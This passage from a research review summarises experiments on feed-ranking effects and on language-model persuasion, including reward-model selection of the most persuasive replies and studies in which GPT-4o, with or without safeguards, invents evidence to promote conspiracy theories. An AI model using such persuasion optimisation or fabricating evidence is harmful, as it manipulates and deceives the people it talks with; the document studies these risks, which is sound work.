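On a video site, people also choose from what the ranking offers. In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) built a site that looked like YouTube and filled it with real YouTube videos about gun control or the minimum wage. They recruited 8,883 people across four studies. In three of them, participants watched an opening video and then chose up to four more, each from a set of four recommendations. A "balanced" system recommended two videos from each side of the debate, while a "slanted" one recommended three from the side of the video just watched and one from the other.

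Participants' choices mostly followed the mix of videos they were offered. If they had chosen at random, the slanted system would have raised the share of videos they watched from the opening video's side by about 12 percentage points. The actual increase was 12 points among conservatives and 6 among liberals. Under either system, the share of videos that liberals and conservatives watched from their own side was also about 4 to 5 points higher than random choice would produce. The slant affected viewing time too, in one group adding 7.3 minutes to sessions that averaged 23, and in another cutting them by 4.9.

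### How people feel

The ranked tweets made readers feel more of every emotion in the survey. They increased anger by 0.27 SD, anxiety and happiness by 0.12 SD each, and sadness by 0.09 SD. Ranked political tweets increased anger by 0.37 SD. Milli and colleagues had expected the ranked tweets to make readers happier and less angry, since platforms keep the versions of their software that bring people back.

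Those were reactions to single tweets in a questionnaire. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) measured feelings while people used X as they normally would. A browser extension intercepted each participant's ranked feed, used a language model to label the political posts, and reordered the feed. The labels identified posts that expressed at least four of eight attitudes, including hostility to the other party, support for partisan violence and opposition to bipartisan cooperation. These posts made up about 11 per cent of what participants saw before the intervention.

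The experiment ran for ten days in the summer of 2024, and 1,256 people completed it. The first three days served as a baseline. In one part, with 727 people, the researchers moved hostile posts far down the feed for half of the participants, which cut their exposure to such posts by 91 per cent. In the other, with 529 people, they added hostile posts from the participant's own political side to the treatment group's feeds, which raised exposure by 23 per cent. Each part had a control group with an unaltered feed. Participants occasionally rated how they felt at that moment, on a scale from 0 to 100, in short surveys placed among the posts.

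Anger fell by 5.1 points and sadness by 3.7 when participants saw fewer hostile posts, and rose by 5.1 and 4.4 points when they saw more. Calm and excitement did not change. After the experiment ended, Piccardi and colleagues asked about the whole week and found no significant difference in any of the emotions. They conclude that the effects were probably short-lived. Gauthier and colleagues asked about general well-being after seven weeks and found no effect of either feed.

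Someone who opens the app several times a day could have many brief spells of anger without this changing how they answer a survey question about their week. Whether that counts as lasting harm is partly a matter of judgement, but the experiments show no sign that ranking worsens people's general mood.

### How people regard their opponents

Researchers call hostility towards the other political party affective polarisation, and often measure it with a "feeling thermometer" that runs from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). It is separate from disagreement about policy, because two people can agree about taxes and still detest each other's party.

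In Milli and colleagues' audit, the ranked tweets made readers feel worse about their political opponents by 0.17 standard deviations and better about their own side by 0.08. Readers rated their feelings right after each tweet, so the ratings may reflect annoyance with one author more than any change in a settled attitude.

Piccardi and colleagues measured how people felt about the other party as a whole. The day after the experiment, people who had seen fewer hostile posts were 2.1 degrees warmer towards it than their control group, and people who had seen more were 2.5 degrees colder than theirs. In surveys within the feed, the effects were slightly larger, at 3.2 degrees warmer and 2.6 colder. Democrats and Republicans responded alike. The researchers equate the day-after effects with three years or more of the long-term rise in hostility between the American parties. This comparison somewhat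 overstates the result, because the historical change has lasted and nobody knows whether the experimental one would last a month. The estimates are also imprecise. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the warming effect runs from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees, so the true effect could be close to zero.

Removing nearly all hostile posts changed exposure about four times as much as adding some did, yet the two effects were similar in size. Each added post may have had a stronger effect, since the researchers chose posts that matched the reader's politics and took them from other participants' feeds. The estimates are also too imprecise to rule out a real difference between the two effects.

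Gauthier and colleagues found no such effect on the same platform. Seven weeks of X's ranked feed, compared with the chronological one, moved their combined measure of partisanship and affective polarisation by less than 0.01 SD. The two findings are compatible because the experiments changed different things. Piccardi and colleagues singled out hostile posts and left the rest of the feed alone, whereas switching from chronological to ranked posts also brings in more entertainment and fewer news reports. The months before the 2024 election may also have made people more responsive. Together, the two results support only the limited claim that a large enough change in exposure to hostile posts can affect how people regard their opponents. They don't show that X's ranking as a whole had made its users more hostile.

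### What people believe about policy

Liu and colleagues surveyed participants about a week before they used the video site and again right after. They averaged the answers on gun control or the minimum wage into an index from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative). The slanted recommendations had almost no effect on this index, except in one minimum-wage study, where conservatives moved 0.03 to the right and moderates whose first video was conservative moved 0.05. For conservatives in the gun-control study, the data rule out an effect above about 0.04, which is equivalent to 16 per cent of people moving one step on every five-point question.

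The study could detect persuasion. Among moderates with slanted recommendations, those who started with a conservative video ended up slightly more conservative than those who started with a liberal one. A video's argument made some difference, but the mix of recommendations after it made very little.

The fourth study, on the minimum wage, tested the "rabbit hole" idea that recommendations radicalise people by becoming steadily more extreme. Participants watched a fixed series of videos that either grew more extreme or stayed at one level, and the escalation had no detectable effect on their views. Liu and colleagues also found no escalation in the real recommendations they had collected from YouTube, where extreme videos tended to lead to slightly milder ones. However, they had collected these recommendations without any personal viewing history, so a heavy viewer of political videos might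 receive different ones.

Gauthier and colleagues did find that moving people from the chronological feed to the ranked one changed some of their political opinions, but moving people the other way did not change these opinions. Before the experiment, 24 per cent of participants used the chronological feed. The researchers moved some of them to the ranked feed, and this group became 0.12 SD more conservative than those who stayed, on an index of all the questions about policy and current events. They were 4.7 percentage points more likely to give priority to issues that Republicans considered important, such as inflation, immigration and crime. They were also 5.5 points more likely to regard the criminal investigations into Donald Trump as unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to think well of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky.

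The change came mainly from Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views hardly moved, but the sample was too small to test such differences reliably. The University of St.Gallen, where one of the researchers works, suggests in its account of the study that opinions on current issues shift more easily than political identities, which may take far longer than a few weeks to change. It is also easier to form an opinion than to reverse one, and many users probably had no firm view on how a particular prosecution was conducted.

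### Four objections to the null results

People who think feeds hardly matter can cite the Meta experiments, the YouTube studies and the finding that X's ranking did not change partisanship. Critics of that reading have four main objections.

The most common objection is that the treatments were too short. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that twenty-three minutes on a video site can't reproduce years of daily viewing. They reply that short exposure is normal in this field and often does produce effects. In a decade of comparable experiments published in the journal *PNAS*, the median exposure to persuasive material was 101 seconds. If YouTube radicalised people on a mass scale, they argue, some movement should have appeared among people who watched mostly one side for over twenty minutes. This is a good answer to the claim of mass radicalisation, but a weaker one to the idea of slow accumulation.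 A shift too small to detect in one session could still add up over hundreds of them, though it could also fade overnight each time. The longer experiments help only a little. According to Milli and colleagues, Guess and colleagues measured attitudes between two weeks and three months after their experiment began, which is still short compared with the years many people have used Facebook.

A related objection is that the ranked feed has already influenced users by the time an experiment starts, so removing it would show little effect. The asymmetry on X supports this. People new to the ranked feed began to follow more conservative accounts, especially those of political activists. Of those who had switched to it, 11.7 per cent followed at least one conservative account, compared with 8 per cent of the control group. Users continue to see the accounts they followed even without the ranking,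 because the chronological feed shows whatever they follow. At the end of the experiment, Gauthier and colleagues found that the share of posts from conservative accounts in the chronological feed was 9 percentage points higher for those who had used the ranked feed than for the control group. Users who switched from the ranked feed to the chronological one kept following the same accounts, and their opinions did not change.

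The asymmetry could have other explanations. Everyone on the chronological feed had chosen to turn the ranking off. These users were slightly older, better educated and more interested in news, and they may differ in ways the survey didn't measure, such as a stronger wish for control. Gauthier and colleagues reweighted the groups to match on measured characteristics, and the asymmetry remained, but they accept that unmeasured differences could contribute. About three times as many people took part in the second half of the experiment, so a lack of data doesn't explain why that switch showed no effect. The explanation based on follows is plausible but unproven. If it is right, the Meta result is much weaker evidence, because it shows what happens when experienced users lose the ranking, not what the ranking did to them in the first place.

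The objection about platform cooperation is that Meta helped run the 2020 experiments on its own products, and a company with a stake in the answer could influence the design or alter its software during the study. Gauthier and colleagues worked without X's help and also found no political effect when they switched the ranking off, which makes it less likely that Meta's involvement produced the null result. But because they worked independently, they had to rely on most participants' own reports of whether they had stayed on the assigned feed, which 85 per cent said they mostly or always did. X could still have changed its algorithm without telling anyone.

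The most serious objection, which none of these experiments can answer, is that ranking may change what creators post. People who post for an audience notice what gets attention. If angry videos about the road charge reach more people, Dana's shopkeeper may make his next one angrier, and the city council may sharpen the tone of its explainers to compete. Everyone in the city then sees angrier posts, whichever feed they use.

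An experiment that assigns individual users to different feeds cannot detect this, because both groups draw on the same stock of posts. Suppose that 10 per cent of posts would be angry if no platform ranked anything, that this rises to 20 per cent as creators adapt to ranking, and that the ranked feed shows 25 per cent. The experiment compares 25 with 20 and measures a difference of 5 points, but the full effect of ranking is 15 points, 10 of which also reach the control group.

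These figures are invented, and the size of the real effect is unknown. Milli and colleagues and Liu and colleagues both say their designs leave out creators' adaptation. To measure it, researchers would have to change the ranking for whole communities at once, so that the creators in each had reason to respond, and compare the posts that followed. Adaptation could also work in the other direction. X's ranking favoured entertainment, which might lead some people to post less about politics.

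Despite these objections, the null results are still evidence against rapid, mass conversion of experienced users, but they do not show that ranking has no political effect. The experiments also cover only a few platforms at particular times. For example, Gauthier and colleagues' explanation depends on whom people follow, so it may apply less well to an app on which people mostly watch strangers.

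### Harm without an aim to persuade

Ranking posts by predicted reactions can explain these findings if the posts that draw reactions also happen to make people angry or hostile. The findings don't require a system with the goal of making people angry, or one that has learned to shift users' tastes for later reward, as described in the previous section.

Ranking by engagement can increase the number of hostile posts in a feed without favouring hostility itself. In Piccardi and colleagues' data, political posts got more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts got no more than moderate ones. Before the intervention, 32 per cent of the posts participants saw were political, and a third of those were hostile. If a ranking system raised the political share to 48 per cent without favouring hostility, hostile posts would rise from about 11 to about 16 per cent of the feed. X's ranking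 may favour hostility more directly, as Milli and colleagues' comparison with the chronological feed suggests. Piccardi and colleagues examined posts that X had already picked for their likely engagement, which would make any further difference between hostile and moderate posts harder to see.

The rightward shift on X is harder to interpret. X's ranking may have promoted conservative posts because they drew more reactions that summer, or because somebody had adjusted it to. Gauthier and colleagues note that a feed's effects depend on its owner's preferences. But they also note that an earlier study found Twitter's ranking favoured right-wing content in 2016, long before Musk bought the company. Their experiment shows that the feed influenced people, but it was not designed to find out why the ranking favoured conservative posts.

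By the earlier definitions, most of this is influence rather than persuasion, and whether any of it is manipulation depends on how the feed influenced people. A user who finds an activist's argument convincing and follows him has arguably been persuaded by the activist. It is harder to argue that a feed respects her judgement when it angers her with posts she says she doesn't want. Either case can leave her worse off without anyone having planned it, so looking for bad intentions at the company would miss the problem.

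### Reranking as a remedy

If the selection of posts alone can do harm, a different selection should be able to reduce that harm without deleting any posts. *Embedding Democratic Values into Social Media AIs via Societal Objective Functions* (2023) proposed turning social scientists' measures of anti-democratic attitudes into a ranking objective. In a laboratory test with a fixed feed, this ranking reduced hostility between the parties. Piccardi and colleagues then applied the method to people's own feeds on X, where users could still reach the demoted posts if they scrolled far enough. Afterwards, 74 per cent of participants across all the groups said they had noticed no effect on their experience of X, which makes it less likely that people gave the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

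Ranking by what users say they want is a less political alternative, because the platform does not have to decide which attitudes are bad for democracy. Milli and colleagues simulated it by reordering the twenty or so tweets that each user had rated. The resulting feed was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's, mainly because it dropped tweets from the user's political opponents and tweets that attacked the user's own side. Attacks on opponents were about as common as before, apparently because people mind hostility much less when it is aimed at somebody else. The feed did not significantly improve how users felt about their opponents.

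Milli and colleagues changed their simulation so that when a user wanted two tweets equally, it chose the one without hostility instead of choosing at random. This greatly reduced hostile content without showing people more posts from their own side. The pool held only twenty tweets, half of them from Twitter's engagement ranking, and civil posts from the other party may have been scarce among them. A platform with millions of posts to choose from might do better.

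Showing people better content doesn't always change their attitudes. Liu and colleagues cite an experiment by Haroon and colleagues with more than 2,000 frequent YouTube users. Nudges led them to watch more balanced news but had no detectable effect on their views. If feed ranking shapes beliefs through the accounts it leads people to follow, a reranked feed would protect new users more than it would change the minds of existing users, who have already chosen whom to follow.

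Platforms will also want to know whether demoting hostile posts reduces engagement. Piccardi and colleagues found no statistically significant loss, and time on the site and daily visits barely differed, but their figures don't rule out a loss. People shown fewer hostile posts reshared 0.46 per cent of posts and liked 4.15 per cent, compared with 0.74 and 4.96 per cent in the control group. With 727 participants, these differences may be due to chance. A company that ran the same test on millions of users would soon find out whether they were real. If they were, it would have a commercial reason not to demote hostile posts.

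## How conversation with a language model changes beliefs

Unlike a post in a feed, a chatbot can respond to Dana's objections, because the language model generates each reply from the whole conversation. Someone writing a leaflet about the road charge has to guess what readers doubt, and much of the leaflet will address doubts Dana doesn't have. The model can also produce evidence on almost any subject within seconds, including how other cities have treated early deliveries. A human campaigner would have had to read about that beforehand.

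In most of the experiments below, researchers told a model to argue openly for one side of a question, and participants agreed to talk to it. The results therefore measure how persuasive a model can be under those conditions, which may be uncommon in daily life.

### Conversation and static text

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after discussing it with one of 19 language models. The researchers instructed the model to argue for a particular position. The experiments covered 707 issues, with a balance of left-wing and right-wing positions. Participants could leave after two turns and still be paid, but the conversations averaged seven turns and nine minutes.

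Some participants instead read a 200-word persuasive message written by the same model. Hackenburg and colleagues found that, compared with a control group, a message from OpenAI's GPT-4.5 moved opinions by 6.9 points. A conversation moved them 3.6 points further, a gain of 52 per cent over the message. With GPT-4o, the gain from conversation was 2.9 points, or 41 per cent. Part of the gain may come from length, because seven turns of conversation contain far more material than 200 words.

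Not every study has found such a gain. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) compared generic messages on controversial US issues with messages customised to the reader and messages that drew the reader into an exchange. Neither approach was clearly more persuasive than a generic message. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the studies with contrary results were smaller than theirs, and a small study can easily miss a difference of three points.

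Conspiracy theories are a harder test, since many psychologists have assumed that evidence doesn't change believers' minds. In *Just the Facts* (2026), Costello, Pennycook and Rand asked American adults to describe a conspiracy theory they found convincing and explain why. A language model summarized each answer in one statement, and participants rated from 0 to 100 how confident they were that it was true. The analysis included only those who rated it 50 or higher. A model then argued against the theory, and participants rated the statement again.

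In an experiment with 903 people, a full conversation with GPT-5.2 lowered belief in conspiracy theories by 14.6 points, a single message lowered it by 11.8, and a conversation about an unrelated subject lowered it by 1.4. After adjusting for initial belief, Costello and colleagues estimate that the single message kept 79 per cent of the conversation's effect, with a plausible range from 58 to 101 per cent. That range includes the political result, in which GPT-4.5's static message achieved about 66 per cent of the effect of its conversations. The message about conspiracy theories also had an advantage over an ordinary leaflet, because the model wrote it after reading the participant's own reasons for believing. One exchange, in which a person explains her view and gets an answer, may therefore provide much of the effect of a conversation.

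### Size, training and instructions

To test whether larger models are more persuasive, Hackenburg and colleagues gave open models of different sizes the same conversational training. Each tenfold increase in the computation used for a model's initial training added about 1.8 points to its effect on opinions.

Among commercial models, which each company trains further in its own way, size made no clear difference. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved opinions by 11.8 points, more than GPT-4.5 (10.5) or xAI's Grok-3 (9.1), although both are thought to be much larger. In a direct comparison, it also moved opinions 3.5 points more than the August 2024 version did. The two versions are probably the same size, so the gain presumably came from post-training, though outsiders can't see what OpenAI changed. Across all the models, the researchers' trend line predicts that using a hundred times more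 computation than the largest models then used would add only 3.2 points.

The researchers also tried to make models more persuasive. They trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how much a reply would change the other person's opinion. At each turn, the persuading model wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the system sent the one predicted to change the user's opinion most. Unlike the reward models behind ordinary chatbots, this predictor explicitly rewarded influencing the user.

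The method raised the average effect of two open models from Meta by 2.3 points, from a base of 7.3. The smaller model has 8 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, and many models of that size can run on a laptop. Its effect rose from about 6 to about 9 points, matching that of the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Persuasive models are therefore not confined to companies with large computing budgets. Commercial models gained only 0.6 points on average, possibly because their candidate replies were too similar for the choice between them to matter much. Training the open models to imitate some 9,000 especially persuasive conversations did not measurably increase their effect.

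Simple instructions mattered about as much. Hackenburg and colleagues randomly gave the models one of eight prompts. A basic prompt told the model only to be as persuasive as it could, and the others added a strategy from research on persuasion, such as storytelling. The most successful prompt told the model to present facts and evidence. It moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for the basic prompt. Two strategies did worse than the basic prompt: moral reframing, which presents a policy in terms of the listener's own moral values, and deep canvassing, which relies on a sympathetic exchange of experiences.

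The researchers estimate that the best combination of model, training and instructions would move opinions by 15.9 points, and by 26.5 points among people who initially disagreed with the position. People who disagree with a position can move further toward it, so the 26.5-point figure isn't directly comparable with averages for everyone.

### Against human persuaders

Earlier comparisons often found AI and human persuaders about equally effective. Huang and Wang (2023) combined 121 randomised experiments with a total of 53,977 participants. *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?* reports that they found AI and human communicators had similar effects on attitudes and behaviour, but AI was less effective at changing people's intentions. Because the analysis dates from 2023, it is weak evidence about current language models.

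In *This House Debates AI*, Belluzzo, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) tested Llama 3.1 405B, an older language model from Meta, against 20 experienced human debaters in 100 Oxford-style debates, in which two sides argue for and against a motion. Five raters judged each debate without knowing who had taken part. The model won 51.2 per cent of the time and ranked sixth of the 21 debaters on average score. It generally scored higher than the humans for presentation, including clarity and confidence, and about the same for convincingness and evidence.

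Newer models did much better in a contest that measured changes of opinion directly. In *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments, with 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In three of them, participants discussed a UK policy by text with either an AI model or a human persuader, without being told which. The models, which included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, were told to use information to argue their case. A control group chatted with ChatGPT about a non-political topic.

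The researchers gave the human side a lot of help. They ran a tournament among 1,154 online workers to find the most persuasive, 87 of whom took part in the main experiment. They also recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues, had three weeks' notice and about eight hours of paid preparation, and could win a £1,000 prize. Another group consisted of 19 professional canvassers, whose median career total was about 10,000 conversations.

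| Persuader | Average shift in opinion, in points |
|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Best performers from the tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI models | about 13 |

None of the 318 estimates for individual human persuaders in the first two experiments was higher than the AI average. The AI models were also more persuasive on all ten issues. Their lead was larger among people who initially opposed the position, and among those who knew less about the subject.

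For the second experiment, 43 of the debaters returned for coaching. A practice tool let them argue against the AI that had beaten them and see how far each of their own conversations had moved the other person. It also showed them what the AI would have written in their place at any point. After two four-hour sessions, they wrote longer messages and made 54 per cent more factual claims, but their gain in persuasiveness was too small to distinguish from chance. They were still 4.1 points behind the AI in that experiment.

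The AI lost its advantage over the coached debaters when the researchers held its replies to roughly the debaters' length and speed. The debaters had written about 54 words per reply and taken about 95 seconds, while the AI had averaged 294 words in under a second. With the limits in place, the estimated difference between them was zero, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 1.7 points either way. The AI's advantage over experts in these conversations therefore seems to depend on how much it can write in the time, and there is little sign that it chose better arguments.

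The fourth experiment measured behaviour instead of opinion. Participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers. The canvassers' firm had raised £824,297 for the charity between 2016 and 2023. The AI had instructions to explain what individual donations achieve. Compared with a control conversation, the AI raised the average gift by 21.3 pence and the canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence. More people gave something after talking to the AI, and those who gave also gave more. Giving away part of an unexpected pound is a much smaller decision than choosing a candidate or setting up a monthly donation.

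Several differences may explain why AI won this contest easily but only tied in the Oxford-style debates. The models in the contest were newer. In the 2025 experiments, the open Meta models, including Llama 3.1 405B, moved opinions by an average of 7.3 points before any training in persuasion. That is much closer to the human experts' result than to the newer models' result, though the instructions and control groups differed. Debate judges also don't take part in the conversation, so the model cannot respond to their doubts. They can also think that one side performed better without changing their minds.

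The contest favoured AI in some respects. Debaters and canvassers usually speak aloud, but here they had to type, could not paste in prepared answers, and could not write while waiting for a reply. They were also trying to persuade strangers. Hackenburg and colleagues did not test people the listener already trusted, such as a friend or family doctor, who might be more persuasive than the debaters and canvassers.

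### Why facts seem to do most of the work

The success of the prompt that asked for facts suggests that models persuade mainly by supplying information. But people might also change their minds because a chatbot is patient and friendly, or because they regard a machine as neutral. To separate these explanations, Costello and colleagues ran an experiment with 1,290 believers in conspiracy theories and changed one feature of the conversation at a time.

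| Version of the conversation | Average fall in belief, in points |
|---|---|
| Standard | 10.9 |
| Participants knew the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| Researchers presented it as a debate | 11.9 |
| Model had instructions to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| Replies about half as long | 13.8 |
| Model had instructions to persuade without facts or reasoning | 3.8 |

Only the version without facts or reasoning was clearly weaker than the standard one. The model still told participants that their theory was false, but relied on stories, analogies and appeals to feeling. For example, it often asked people who doubted the official account of the 11 September attacks to think of the victims and the rescuers. This version removed evidence, sources and logical argument together, so the experiment can't show which of them mattered most. The experiment was also too small to detect modest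 differences, so it could have missed a contribution of several points from a feature such as the model's apparent neutrality.

Other evidence suggests that deference to AI explains little of the effect. People who distrusted AI changed their beliefs somewhat less, but still by more than 10 points on average across three experiments. Costello and colleagues also cite Boissin and colleagues (2025), whose participants changed their beliefs about as much when they thought they were talking to a human expert.

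Facts seem to make chatbots more persuasive in elections too. Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Are Shockingly Good at Political Persuasion* reported that conversations with chatbots can measurably change voters' choices. According to Costello and colleagues, Lin and colleagues (2025) ran experiments around that year's Canadian and Polish elections and found that models were far less persuasive when they could not make factual claims.

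In the 2025 study of political issues, Hackenburg and colleagues counted the checkable claims in each conversation. Across the eight prompts, each additional claim was associated with another 0.3 points of opinion change. In the contest with human experts, slowing and shortening the AI's replies cut its claims from about 37 to about 12 per conversation. Participants' ratings of how strong its arguments were and how much they had learned fell by about 12 points, while their sense that it understood them fell by about 7. Among the human and AI groups in the first two experiments, the average number of claims accounted for 89 per cent of the differences in persuasiveness. These patterns fit the idea that information persuades, but no experiment randomly varied the number of claims alone, so faster and longer replies could also work by leaving people less time to think of objections.

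The results of the shorter conversations about conspiracy theories are hard to explain on this account. Halving the length of the replies cut the number of claims from 26.2 to 17.7. At 0.3 points per claim, losing 8.5 claims should have made the conversation about 2.6 points less effective. Instead, it was 2.7 points more effective, with a plausible range from 1.5 points less to 6.9 points more. Costello and colleagues suggest that persuasion may depend on the right evidence rather than the volume. Their participants had stated why they believed the theory, so the model could address those reasons in its first few claims. Opinions on a policy such as the road charge rest on many considerations, and a model that covers more of them is more likely to reach one that matters to Dana. Additional claims may also have less effect as their number grows, so that going from 12 claims to 20 achieves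 more than going from 20 to 28.

Whether this counts as rational persuasion depends partly on whether people can examine the claims. A typical conversation contained 37 claims in 14 minutes, which leaves about 23 seconds for each. Hackenburg and colleagues note that people may treat a large number of arguments as a sign of a strong case. If so, this mental shortcut would make the model more persuasive even when every claim was true. In the 2025 experiments, the settings that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

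### How much personal data adds

Evidence is mixed for the common expectation that language models will become most persuasive by using personal data, as recommenders do, to tailor their arguments to each listener.

Some evidence suggests that tailoring a message to its reader makes it more persuasive. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* (Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky, 2024) studied political advertisements matched to people's personalities. People judged these more persuasive than generic ones, according to *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field. The survey also summarises *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), in which GPT-4 debated people. GPT-4 was about as persuasive as a human opponent in general, and significantly more persuasive when it had a few personal details about the other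 person.

Larger experiments have found little benefit from personalisation. In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) gave GPT-4 personal data to use in writing political messages. The messages were persuasive, but the tailored ones were not significantly more persuasive than the others. The 2025 experiments with nearly 77,000 people tested three methods of personalisation. The first gave the model each participant's initial rating and their written explanation of it. The second trained models on conversations labelled with this information and nine other details, including age and party. The third used the same data to train a reward model that picked the most promising replies. On average, personalisation added 0.43 points to an effect of 8.5 points, and no method added more than 1 point.

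Some of the disagreement may come from what the studies measured. People can judge an advertisement persuasive without being persuaded by it, so Simchon and colleagues' result is compatible with a small effect on opinions. In the GPT-4 debates, the model clearly beat human opponents when it had personal details but not when it lacked them. This doesn't show that the details made GPT-4 better, which would require comparing the two versions of GPT-4 directly. The difference between them could be much smaller than the comparisons with humans suggest.

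Sample size also matters. If opinions have a standard deviation of 25 points, a simple experiment would need about 53,000 people in each of two groups to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 0.43 points. Adjusting for people's initial opinions reduces this number considerably, but most experiments would still be far too small. If the real benefit is about half a point, a small experiment that finds a statistically significant benefit has probably overestimated it.

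Conversation may also make a profile less useful. Dana's chatbot had no data about her at first, but it could discuss early deliveries as soon as she mentioned the bakery. The "non-personalised" models in the 2025 experiments could respond to their partners in the same way, so the profile may have added little that the conversation didn't reveal. This can't explain Hackenburg and Margetts's result, because their participants read a message and couldn't reply. A simpler explanation is that age, party and similar details are poor predictors of which argument will persuade a particular person.

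Chatbots might be more persuasive if they had better data about the user. In *Sensed but Not Told*, Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026) had 24 people argue with a chatbot through a virtual reality headset that recorded their heart rate and pupil size. In some conversations, the chatbot received these signals and had instructions to infer the person's state and adapt its tone. Participants moved towards the chatbot's position in 53 per cent of those conversations, compared with 26 per cent of the others. Before they knew about the signals, they also rated the adaptive chatbot 1.4 points more persuasive on a seven-point scale.

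The study is too small to be strong evidence, and the extra instructions make its results hard to interpret. With the signals on, the chatbot asked fewer questions and made more plain statements, which could have affected people whether or not it read their state correctly. Wei and colleagues did not test how accurately it did so. Their study does cover information that changes from moment to moment and that a person can't easily withhold, which earlier studies of age, party and personality did not.

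For now, language models rely much less on personal data to persuade than recommenders do. In the 2025 experiments, a language model with no profile of its user was about 95 per cent as persuasive as it was with one. Rules that limit the collection of personal data could make it harder for a feed to select content for Dana, but they would do little to stop a chatbot from persuading her with general arguments and whatever she chose to mention.

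### How long the change lasts

When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants a month after the first of their 2025 experiments, between 36 and 42 per cent of GPT-4o's effect remained. For the experiment comparing AI with human experts, the researchers followed up in September 2026, surveying 2,782 of the people who had discussed a policy five to ten months earlier. Among these respondents, the AI's effect fell from 12.9 points immediately after the conversation to 1.9 points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.4 to 3.3. The human persuaders' effect fell from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero.

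The studies differed in their models and issues, but together they suggest that most of the change in opinion disappears early and a small part persists. If an effect shrank to 40 per cent of its original size in the first month and kept shrinking by the same proportion each month, about 0.01 per cent would remain after ten months. The later follow-up found about 14 per cent.

The part of the effect that lasted makes it less likely that participants had merely told the researchers what they seemed to want to hear. The AI's effect also faded proportionally no more than the human persuaders' effect. Psychologists have found that opinions people adopt without much thought tend to fade faster, so this is evidence that the AI's long, rapid replies didn't work mainly by discouraging thought.

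Changes in belief about conspiracy theories may last longer than changes in views on policy. Costello and colleagues report that the effect in their original 2024 study persisted for two months without substantive change. A specific rebuttal may be easier to remember than a general shift on a policy. Someone can remember, for example, that the flag on the moon stood out because of a horizontal rod. A person who has come to support a road charge will keep hearing arguments against it. No experiment has followed both kinds of belief over the same period, so this remains a guess.

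Neither the AI's nor the canvassers' effect on donations was detectable about four and a half months after the fundraising conversations, when the researchers gave participants another £1 and the same choice. This matters less to a fundraiser, who needs to persuade someone only at the moment of giving, than to a political campaign, which needs the change to last until polling day. A chatbot could return to the subject many times before then, but Hackenburg and colleagues leave open whether repeated conversations would maintain the original change or add to it.

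## False claims, hidden aims and pressure tactics

A recommender can promote a false or frightening post, but it cannot write one or defend it. A language model can, for example, invent the claim that a road charge is a cover for tracking residents, make up a leaked memo to support it, and answer a resident who asks why no newspaper has reported it.

The danger from persuasive language models depends partly on whether lies and pressure persuade people as well as honest argument does. Researchers have tested this by giving models false positions to defend or aims to hide from the people they were talking to.

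### Arguing for a conspiracy theory

Honest argument might have an advantage, because true claims usually have better evidence behind them and people may notice when evidence is weak. But a liar can invent whatever evidence would be most convincing. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) compared honest and dishonest argument in four experiments with 3,996 American adults.

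Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. The researchers kept only people who answered between 25 and 75, so that every rating had room to rise or fall. A model then argued for or against the theory, and in three of the experiments its instructions allowed it to invent evidence. An automated fact-check classified 91 per cent of the theories as false.

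The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o with nearly all of its usual safeguards removed. Arguing for the conspiracy theory raised belief in it by 13.6 points, and arguing against it lowered belief by 12.1. The difference in size between these effects could be due to chance. The second experiment used the ordinary GPT-4o, which raised belief by 11.9 points when arguing for the theory and lowered it by 12.9 when arguing against it. The ordinary model tried to promote the theory in 97 per cent of the conversations where it was instructed to, so its safeguards made little difference.

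Rebuttals produced large changes in belief more often than lies did, which these averages don't show. In the first experiment, 16 per cent of people who heard the case against their theory moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7 per cent of those who heard the case for it. Lies tended to make a theory seem somewhat more plausible to many people, while rebuttals led a smaller number to abandon it.

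Participants nevertheless rated the misleading model's arguments as stronger and said it gave them more new information, and their trust in AI rose more. This may be partly because they already half-believed the theory the model argued for. Across the four experiments, people who trusted AI were easier to persuade in either direction and frequent users were harder to persuade, while age and political views made no reliable difference.

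In the fourth experiment, Costello and colleagues also asked participants to write a mock social media post about the theory before and after the conversation. After a model argued against the theory, the share of people willing to post in its favour fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the share willing to post against it rose by 22.2. When three of the four newer models in this experiment were told to argue for the theory, the share willing to post in its favour rose by less than 9 points, which could be chance. With the fourth, GPT-5.2, it fell by 20.8 points because that model mostly argued against the theory instead. The researchers suggest that people are more careful in public because spreading a falsehood can damage their reputation. Nobody posted anything publicly, so this is evidence only about intentions.

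### Corrections, accuracy instructions and refusals

Before they left, participants who had heard the case for a conspiracy theory read that the AI might have lied. They then talked to a new copy of GPT-4o, which had the full transcript and instructions to rebut each false claim. In the first experiment, this lowered belief in the theory by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its starting level.

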